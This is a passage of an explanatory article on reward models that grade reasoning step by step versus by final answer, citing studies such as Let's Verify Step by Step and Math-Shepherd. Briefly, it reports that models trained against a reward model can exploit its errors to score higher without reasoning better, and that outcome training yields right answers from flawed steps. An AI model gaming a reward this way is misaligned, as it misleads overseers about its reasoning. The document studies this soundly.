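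Agreement is lower on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and still discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of five annotators gave the same label. In a pilot study in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six people label solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

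### From labels to scores

An ORM and a PRM both estimate the probability that something is correct, and developers usually train both with binary cross-entropy. This loss is small when the model gives a high probability to things labelled correct and a low probability to things labelled incorrect. The formulas below follow Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, with a minus sign added so that lower values are better:

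ORM loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

PRM loss = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ)]

For the ORM, *y* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and *r* is the ORM's score for the solution. For the PRM, *y*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the label and score for step *i*, and the formula sums the losses over all steps. If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

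In Uesato and colleagues' study, the ORM also gets a label after every step. The face-mask problem described earlier shows how the two kinds of label differ in this setup. The scores in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Step | ORM label | PRM label | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 outings × 2 changes = 6 masks a day | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
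| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

This reward model gives a low score to the second step, which is nonsense. Its total loss is 2.92 with the ORM labels and 0.69 with the PRM labels. Training on the ORM labels would therefore raise its score for the faulty step, while training on the PRM labels would lower it.

Once trained, a reward model can rank solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and used a verifier to pick the best of many sampled solutions to each. An ORM can rank solutions by its score at the end of each one, but a PRM's step scores first have to be combined. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of OpenAI's 2023 study, multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step was correct. Ten steps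 with scores of 0.95 give a product of about 0.60, so this method slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference to the results.

Uesato and colleagues used a weighted vote. They added up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reached the same final answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and took the highest-scoring solution with that answer. A plain majority vote counts every solution equally and needs no reward model.

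### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. In the most process-based method without a reward model, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. In the most outcome-based method, the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions with the right answer, then repeated the procedure.

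They also used reward models in place of the answer check. With an ORM, they kept the highest-scoring of the 96 solutions. With a PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the best one and continued from there. They trained the PRM on 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

To measure trace error, annotators read 200 solutions from each model that had reached the correct answer. The ranges in the table show how much the annotators disagreed. The lower figure includes only solutions in which both annotators found a mistake, and the upper figure includes those in which either did.

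| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Rewarding right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
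| Reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Models trained to imitate human solutions and models rewarded for right answers gave wrong final answers at similar rates, even though rewarding answers required only the final answer to each problem. But the model that learned from answers made many more reasoning mistakes when it got the answer right. In one randomly chosen example, the model had to work out how many more crates a bread seller needed to sell to reach a target of 120 after selling 65. It miscounted the sales as 55 and subtracted them from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number sold and subtracted that from 120, getting the right answer, 55.

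Reinforcement learning against a reward model removed most of these mistakes, and an ORM worked about as well as a PRM. Trace error was 3.4% with the ORM and 3.8% with the PRM, a difference of less than one solution in 200. However, the ORM result was not due to outcome-based feedback alone, because the model had first been trained to imitate human solutions. The model trained only against an ORM is a better test of outcome-based feedback, since it learned from only the five human solutions in its prompt. Its trace error was 5.5%.

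The PRM was not purely process-based either. The researchers had so few step labels that they started its training from the finished ORM. They were therefore comparing an ORM with one that had received some extra training on step labels.

The ranges are wide because the annotators often disagreed. For the model rewarded for right answers, both annotators found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and only one did in another 23.8%. Across the evaluation, agreement on whether a whole trace was correct had a kappa of only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues suggest that mistakes are harder to spot when the answer is right. They also disagreed with the annotators on one of five randomly chosen "errors", which an annotator had marked because of a blank line. The ranges for imitation and for rewarding answers overlap, but imitation had fewer mistakes on both the strict and the lenient count, so the study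 is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

The reward models also helped decide when not to answer. When the researchers let the system that combined imitation with a PRM skip the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Its error fell roughly fivefold, compared with about threefold for the model trained on right answers. This may be because a reward model can judge an answer better when the steps leading to it are usually sound.

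### Why an answer-trained reward model learned to recognise good steps

The ORM's success was unexpected because its labels contained no information about individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions on 162 solutions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77%.

Part of this gap is expected. If a solution has three good steps and goes wrong on the fourth, the outcome label is "incorrect" for every step, while the step label is "correct" for the first three. An ORM can't detect the later mistake from those three steps alone, so a reasonable prediction will often match the step label.

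This can't explain the result on the last step, where the ORM again agreed more with the step labels. There, the two kinds of label differ only when the solution has a right answer and a wrong step. The ORM must therefore have rejected more than half of these solutions, even though its training data labelled such solutions correct. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

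They warned that this might be special to mathematics. It may depend on the answer being hard to find without the reasoning, and on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. Many factual questions meet neither condition. Asked which river flows through Hungary's capital, a model can correctly answer the Danube while naming the wrong capital in its reasoning, so the outcome label gives an ORM little information about the false step.

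Even in mathematics, solutions with right answers contain wrong steps more often than the DeepMind study suggested. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of the MATH dataset, 32.2% on a set of olympiad-level problems and 51.8% on a harder set. Some of these errors were missing justifications rather than false statements, but other cases are plainly invalid. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and then wrote x = 73, the correct value.

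*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained by rewarding right answers. On 146 competition problems, 80.1% of the answers were right, but people judged only 39.7% of the solutions to be soundly reasoned, so about half of the right answers came from unsound reasoning. Guo and colleagues blame outcome-based training, but they tested no comparable model trained on steps, so they did not show that training on steps would have done better. Their standard was also stricter than factual truth, since they failed solutions that relied on a general rule guessed from a few cases, even when the rule was true.

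More recent models seem to do better. Yeadon and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, used an automatic check for arithmetic slips in solutions with correct answers from five leading models. The check flagged between 0.6% and 14.3% of these solutions, depending on the model. The differences were partly due to how much arithmetic each model wrote out.

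Rewarding answers can also improve reasoning in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, models rewarded only for their answers improved from early in training. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result, because sound reasoning can become more common while many right answers still come with flawed reasoning.

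Later work also supports the finding that models can learn to judge steps when trained only on answer labels. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B judged steps better than models trained specifically as PRMs. During training, models often got better at judging steps before they got better at solving the problems. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows how to get step scores from an ORM trained only on answer labels.

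But an ordinary ORM is much worse than a PRM at locating mistakes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both on the ProcessBench solutions. The models had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. The F1 score is high only if a model does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. An ORM with 72 billion parameters scored 38.9, while a PRM of the same size scored 78.3. Two models trained with the method from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* scored about 31. The ORM still beat several small PRMs, so it had learned something about steps, as the DeepMind result would suggest.

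### PRM800K and the comparison on harder problems

The OpenAI study by Lightman and colleagues collected far more human labels and used harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Annotators labelled each step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They saw the right final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. For most of the work, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

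Lightman and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM, both based on GPT-4, and used each to select one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The solution selected by the PRM had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead over the ORM, 29 problems, widened as the number of solutions grew.

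These headline figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. To make the PRM's data more useful, the researchers repeatedly looked for solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and sent those to the annotators. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions had a correct answer. Because an ORM trained on this data would have had mostly failures to learn from, the researchers instead trained it on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM was trained on.

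A second experiment on smaller models made a fairer comparison. Human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM as the annotator. They trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions, with labels that differed as follows:

| Label | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | Whether each step was correct, up to the first mistake |
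| Whole-solution labels from the large PRM | Whether the large PRM accepted every step |
| Final-answer labels | Whether the answer matched the key |

Whole-solution labels beat final-answer labels because they reject solutions that reach a right answer through a mistake. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data because they also show where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues call the whole-solution labels "outcome supervision", although these labels depend on the steps as well as the answer.

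In the smaller experiment, labelling mainly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. The experiment's main weakness is that its labels came from a PRM rather than people, so it doesn't show how well the results would hold with human disagreement and error.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether step labels improve final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of labelling. They had about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues, and their smaller experiment suggested that a few step labels and many answer labels give similar results. As the number of step labels grew, they gave better results than answer labels.

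The difficulty of the problems may also have played a part. Wang and colleagues, who labelled steps automatically, found a larger gap on MATH than on GSM8K. In one of their tests, using a PRM instead of an ORM raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.5% on MATH, but only from 91.8% to 93.2% on GSM8K. Which gap is larger depends on the measure, however, because GSM8K left far less room for improvement. The PRM removed about 17% of the remaining errors there and about 7% on MATH. In Lightman and colleagues' results, the PRM was ahead at every level of difficulty. On the easiest problems, the ORM did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because it rated some wrong ones too highly.

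### The claim about hallucination

In its announcement of the study, OpenAI describes process supervision as a way to detect hallucinations. It also claims an alignment benefit, because the method "directly trains the model to produce a chain-of-thought" that people endorse. The experiments don't test this second claim, since the PRM only chose among finished solutions and gave no feedback to the model that wrote them.

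Lightman and colleagues did not measure trace error either. They judged each reward model by whether the solutions it selected had the right final answer. A PRM trained to detect wrong steps probably selects solutions with fewer of them, but the figures of 78.2% and 72.4% don't show this.

The "hallucinations" in question are also errors that a careful reader can find by working through the problem. In one published example, the PRM caught a model applying the difference-of-squares formula to an expression that wasn't a difference of squares. In another, it missed a false claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it repeats every 10. To catch the statement that Hungary's capital is Bucharest, an annotator or a PRM needs the correct answer, either already learned or looked up.

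There is some evidence that the method works outside competition mathematics. On recent school-level exam questions, the PRM chose correct solutions more often than the ORM in chemistry (80.0% compared with 68.9%) and physics (86.7% compared with 77.8%). But the test had only 60 chemistry and 45 physics questions, and Lightman and colleagues describe the change in subject as modest. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics, and researchers have since compared the two kinds of reward model across fourteen domains.

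The study therefore gives good evidence that step labels help a reward model find errors in reasoning, but much weaker evidence on whether they help it find false statements about the world.

### How the advantage of step labels has held up

The PRM's advantage in choosing final answers has not held up consistently. Zhang and colleagues had reward models choose among eight solutions to each problem on seven benchmarks. On average, their 72-billion-parameter PRM chose the right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an ORM of the same size. A smaller PRM trained on PRM800K reached 64.9%, below the 66.2% for a majority vote.

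This doesn't directly contradict the OpenAI result, because the PRM's lead there grew with the number of solutions, and eight is far fewer than 1,860. The PRM800K annotators had also labelled solutions from a different model. Zhang and colleagues further point out that if a PRM correctly rejects a solution with a right answer but a wrong step, this kind of test can count that as a failure. The tests may therefore understate a PRM's value to someone who wants the steps to be true.

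Human step labels have held up better for teaching a model to find mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on different kinds of label, the one trained on PRM800K located errors best, with an F1 of 56.5, despite having the least data. Step labels still mattered for this task in the more recent *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), where a PRM with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench.

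Wrong steps are still hard to detect in solutions with right answers. On the harder olympiad-level set, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the mistake in only 28.2% of these solutions, compared with 64.5% for Zhang and colleagues' best PRM. One reason may be that so few of the solutions in PRM800K have right answers. Choosing solutions with convincing wrong answers for annotators to label improves accuracy efficiently, but it gives the PRM few examples of errors that an answer check would miss.

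There is also a theoretical argument that step labels are less necessary than they seem. Lightman and colleagues explain their PRM's advantage by the difficulty of working out, from a wrong answer alone, which step caused it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this difficulty has a limit. They consider responses with *H* steps, each with its own reward, where a learner sees only the total reward for each of *n* responses. The learner finds step rewards that fit these totals and uses them to predict the average total reward of another model. With high probability, its error is at most a constant times:

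*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(*N*/δ) / *n*)

Here *C* measures how much more often the other model takes any particular step in a given situation than the model that produced the data does. *N* is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Under this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth that earlier analyses allowed for.

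The theorem assumes, however, that each total is the true sum of the step rewards. A final-answer check breaks this assumption whenever a right answer follows a false step. The face-mask solution gets full marks even though one of its steps is nonsense, and more labels of the same kind won't correct that. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers mistakes that change the answer, but not false statements that leave the answer right, which are the ones that matter most here.

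*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a PRM can learn to exploit the PRM's errors, scoring higher without reasoning any better. Lightman and colleagues couldn't have observed this because they never used their PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions. Uesato and colleagues did, and human annotators found few errors in the resulting model's solutions, but the researchers ran only five rounds of training on grade-school problems.

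## Step labels made without people

Collecting step labels from people is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce labels automatically. One way is to complete the solution many times from each step and count how often the final answer is right. Another is to have a capable language model judge each step. The first method measures whether a step helps reach the right answer, and only the second is an attempt to judge whether the step is true.

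### Scoring a step by what follows it

Wang and colleagues used the first method to build Math-Shepherd, a PRM for mathematics. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, they give a language model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to that step. The completer writes *N* continuations, and a rule compares each final answer with the answer key. The results give either a hard or a soft label:

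hard label = 1 if at least one of the *N* continuations reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / *N*

If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. It needs no human labels but takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at eight per step.

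The labels helped models reach correct answers. Mistral-7B solved 77.9% of GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning, 81.8% after training against an ORM and 84.1% after training against the Monte Carlo PRM. On MATH, the figures were 28.6%, 31.3% and 33.0%. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the steps became more accurate.

Monte Carlo labels are still outcome-based feedback, because the only information behind them is whether some final answers match the key.

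### Why a useful step need not be true

Response B to the river question opens with the false statement that Hungary's capital is Bucharest. If the completer associates Hungary directly with the Danube, many of its continuations will still end with the Danube. The invented counts below show how this affects the labels.

| Text before the continuations | True? | Ending with the Danube | Soft label | Hard label |
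|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | – | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | – |
| "Hungary's capital is Budapest." | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| "Hungary's capital is Bucharest." | No | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| "Hungary borders Portugal." | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |

All three statements get the same hard label. The soft label is lower for the Bucharest statement only because that error makes the right answer a little less likely. The statement about Portugal has no effect on the answer, so its soft label is the completer's usual success rate on the question. True steps can also be labeled wrong, since a step gets a 0 if the completer can't finish the problem from there. Usefulness is a better guide to correctness in mathematics, where a wrong number usually carries through to the answer.

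Sampling more continuations makes the hard label more lenient. If a single continuation succeeds with probability *r*, then:

probability of a hard label of 1 = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

For a step with *r* = 0.1, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw the effect when they compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 GSM8K steps. The labels matched their judgements 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows formally that positive labels are least reliable on steps from which few continuations succeed.

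Zhang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of requiring more successes before labelling a step correct. The resulting PRMs got worse as the threshold rose from one to seven successes out of eight. A stricter threshold probably also rejects many sound steps in hard problems, where even a good start often leads to a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is really a value model, which predicts future success. Their results fit this description. When they used such PRMs to choose among finished solutions, the score of the last step worked better than the product of all the scores or the lowest score. With PRMs trained on human or model-judged labels, the last step's score worked worse than either.

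### How often Monte Carlo labels disagree with people

The 86% agreement came from a small sample of easy problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K, which covers harder problems. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across the seven models used to write the continuations. It was only 63.1% with the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

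A stronger completer is less likely to mark sound steps as wrong, but it can miss more real mistakes. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four models to locate the first mistake in the 3,400 human-labelled solutions of ProcessBench. When a model rarely solved a problem, it tended to place the mistake too early, because its continuations failed even from sound steps. The more capable Qwen model often placed the mistake too late on problems it usually solved, because it could repair an error and still reach the answer. Labels were more accurate overall on problems the completer could solve.

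Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels affects the PRM. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by Monte Carlo estimation and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They trained a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Locating the first mistake (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight solutions |
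|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. The differences in choosing answers are small, but their direction is what one would expect if Monte Carlo labels train a PRM to predict right answers and the other labels train it to recognise sound steps. A developer who compared the PRMs only on choosing answers would have picked the one that was worst at finding mistakes.

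The gap is much wider for solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the mathematical counterpart of response B. ProcessBench contains 521 of these. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in about 19 of them (4%), while one trained on PRM800K found it in about 174 (33%). Both PRMs started from the same model, but their training solutions came from different sources, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Even so, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught very few of the mistakes that an answer check misses.

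### Repairing the labels

Xie and colleagues try to remove false credit before computing the labels. A language model judge reads each successful continuation, and if a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the continuation counts as a failure. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the completer and the judge. They then trained a PRM on the filtered labels and repeatedly replaced any label that differed sharply from the PRM's score. F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 with the filter, and to 57.4 when label replacement was added.

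In one example, a solution factorises 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Training on filtered labels lowered the score to 42.6, and repeated relabelling lowered it to 35.8.

Ding and colleagues instead adjust for the completer's ability. For steps near the estimated first mistake, they divide the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves the problem 60% of the time, a step from which 30% of continuations succeed gets a label of 0.5. This adjustment and more selective training data together raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly better than training on PRM800K. In mathematics, careful processing can therefore compensate for much of the noise in Monte Carlo labels.

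Neither repair would help much with false facts that leave the answer unchanged. A continuation that goes directly from Bucharest to the Danube doesn't correct the first sentence, so Xie and colleagues' filter would still count it as a success. Ding and colleagues' adjustment would raise the label for "Hungary borders Portugal" from 0.75 to 1, because the completer does as well after that sentence as without it.

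### Asking a model to judge each step

A language model used as a judge can reject the sentence about Bucharest even when the final answer is right, if it correctly identifies Budapest as the capital. Its labels therefore depend on the facts it has learned and how carefully it checks, rather than on whether the answer is right despite the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping only solutions for which the judge and Monte Carlo estimation agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these found mistakes much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

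The filter would discard response B, because the judge would mark the first sentence as wrong while the hard Monte Carlo label would be 1. Unfortunately, this means the filter tends to remove examples in which the answer is right despite a false step. But the PRM can still learn to recognise such errors from other solutions. Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on about 1.5 million filtered solutions, found the wrong step in about 290 of the 521 solutions with right answers (56%).

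In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models as judges of solutions, without training them specially for the task. Changing a few words in the instructions sometimes moved F1 by three or four points. Some models tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached their length limit.

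### Reward models that write out a check

Khalifa and colleagues' solution is ThinkPRM, a reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step before labeling it, whereas an ordinary PRM just outputs a number. For example, ThinkPRM might recalculate a surface area and check whether cutting a cube out of a corner changes it before labeling the step correct. The probability it assigns to the word "correct" can serve as a score.

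To make the training data, the researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview write many checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks that had the required format, were not too long and gave every step the same verdict as the human annotators. The method still depends on human step labels, but it used only about 8,000 of them, about 1% of the 712,000 used to train an ordinary PRM on the whole dataset.

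ThinkPRM beat the ordinary PRM by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. When the researchers used it to help choose answers outside mathematics, it also beat the ordinary PRM by 8 percentage points on a set of graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems. This suggests that writing out a check uses abilities the underlying model already has, which a small amount of training can make more reliable.

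The selection rule compares only each check's verdict with human labels, so a check that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning can still enter the training data, as Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge. A written check is easier to inspect than a score, but developers can't assume that its reasoning is sound. ThinkPRM also can't look anything up, so if it has wrongly learned that Bucharest is Hungary's capital, reasoning for longer may only produce a better argument for that error.

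### Why PRMs accept plausible wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that PRMs give high scores to many steps that look reasonable but are wrong. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM accepted 83.3% of correct steps and 49.1% of wrong ones. Not all PRMs share this bias. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its checks like ThinkPRM, accepted only 26.1% of wrong steps but rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

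Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias partly to unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. Training on these labels with cross-entropy, the usual loss, leads to lenient scores. When a PRM can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, it minimises its expected loss by scoring each step 0.731, the share of correct steps. A cut-off of 0.5 then accepts all of them.

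Their correction, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps that follow the same opening, one correct and one wrong. The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the correct and the wrong step, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *r*⁺ increases relative to *r*⁻. Since every pair contains one correct and one wrong step, giving every step a high score does not reduce the loss.

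PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and using them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. They trained first on pairs the PRM could already separate easily, then on harder ones. They left out pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because such pairs are difficult to learn from. The training therefore skipped some of the worst cases of the bias.

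| Further training of the PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Usual loss, with the added pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, without the added pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM method | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Unbalanced labels seem to be only part of the cause. The training data in the second row contained equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, but the PRM still accepted nearly as many wrong steps as before. The original PRM was trained on automatic labels, not PRM800K, so the imbalance in PRM800K can't directly explain its behaviour.

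PRISM accepts fewer wrong steps at the cost of rejecting more correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good exchange and support it with a theorem about choosing among many solutions. Suppose a share *p* of the solutions is correct, and the reward model accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones. However many solutions it can choose from, its chance of choosing a correct one can't exceed:

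*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α)

If the reward model instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some correct ones, its chance of success approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. Real reward models make both kinds of error, so rejecting correct solutions also lowers the limit. If half of the solutions were correct and the error rates in the table applied to whole solutions, the limit would be 58% for the original PRM and 65% for PRISM.

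Results on other tests are mixed. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, PRISM located the mistake in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but it accepted 72.6% of solutions without mistakes, down from 85.5%, and F1 fell slightly. When the researchers used the PRMs to train a small model with GRPO, PRISM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it on two of the harder benchmarks.

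The added pairs also make PRISM less suitable for judging facts, because they can count a true step as wrong only because it comes too soon. In the river question, the method could treat "The river is the Danube" as a bad first sentence because the model hasn't yet named the capital. This trains the PRM to favor reasoning in order, which is useful in a derivation, but it lowers the score of a true statement.

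### What the theory of outcome feedback covers

Step rewards can also be estimated from total rewards, without any of these labels. Jia and colleagues proved a limit on how much more data a learner needs when it sees only the totals. To apply their theorem, a developer splits the data in two, fits step rewards to the totals in the first half, and uses the fit to fill in step rewards for the second half. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the second half. The resulting model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the algorithm's usual error plus a term that shrinks as the data grows.

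Besides requiring totals that are true sums of the step rewards, the theorem makes three important assumptions:

- The developer collected the responses in advance, independently of one another and from a single fixed model.
- The true reward function is among the candidates that the developer considers.
- The data covers every step in every situation that the new model is likely to reach.

The last assumption is hard to meet for language models. The proof relies on different paths leading to the same situation, as when a robot reaches one room through several doors. Errors in the fitted rewards before and after that situation can't keep cancelling out when different paths pass through it. But a language model's situation is usually all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage requirement then applies to whole responses.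 If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to choose each step in a particular ten-step response, it is 1,024 times as likely to write the whole response, and the amount of data needed grows accordingly.

The first assumption excludes the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new responses as training changes it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a problem in that setting that is easy to learn with feedback on every step but not with feedback on outcomes alone.

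Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the model's average total reward. It does not ensure that each fitted step reward is right, let alone that each step is true. A model that always reaches the right answer, the Danube, through a false step about Bucharest can still earn the highest possible reward.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a model trained to maximise the sum of Monte Carlo success rates can end up far from the best one. Suppose one first step leads to the right answer 60% of the time whatever comes next. Another always leads to it if the next step is done well, but the completer never does that next step well. Over two steps, the first option earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the second earns at most 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the worse option.

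The remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the success rate, which reinforcement learning theory calls the step's advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the best model under this reward is also the best under the original one. Setlur and colleagues had already used rewards of this kind in 2024. Applied to the invented counts for the river question, the method gives these rewards:

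| Response | First sentence | Second sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Budapest, Danube) | 0.875 − 0.75 = +0.125 | 1 − 0.875 = +0.125 | +0.25 |
| B (Bucharest, Danube) | 0.625 − 0.75 = −0.125 | 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 | +0.25 |

The sentence about Bucharest now has a negative reward, but the next sentence recovers from the error and gets an equal positive reward, so the false statement does not lower the response's total reward.

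## How claims are checked against documents and tools

A fact-checking pipeline splits a response into separate claims, searches outside the model for evidence on each one and gives each a verdict. This can help with facts that the grader doesn't know, unlike the step labels described so far, which come from an answer key, from people or from what a judge model has already learned.

### One response, step by step

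Suppose a model writes: "Budapest, the capital of Hungary, lies on the Danube. The city dates from 1873, when Buda, Óbuda and Pest merged. It is the loveliest capital in Europe. Its Chain Bridge opened in 1859, although local ferrymen had opposed it." The bridge opened in 1849, not 1859.

A language model first splits the text being checked into claims that each state one thing. Some pipelines leave out opinions, such as "the loveliest capital in Europe", because no evidence could prove or disprove them.

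The pipeline then makes each claim self-contained, so that it can be checked without the surrounding text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", a claim from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A judge that sees only this sentence can't tell which film it refers to.

Next, the pipeline retrieves evidence, usually from Wikipedia or a web search. A language model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The verdicts for the Budapest response might look like this:

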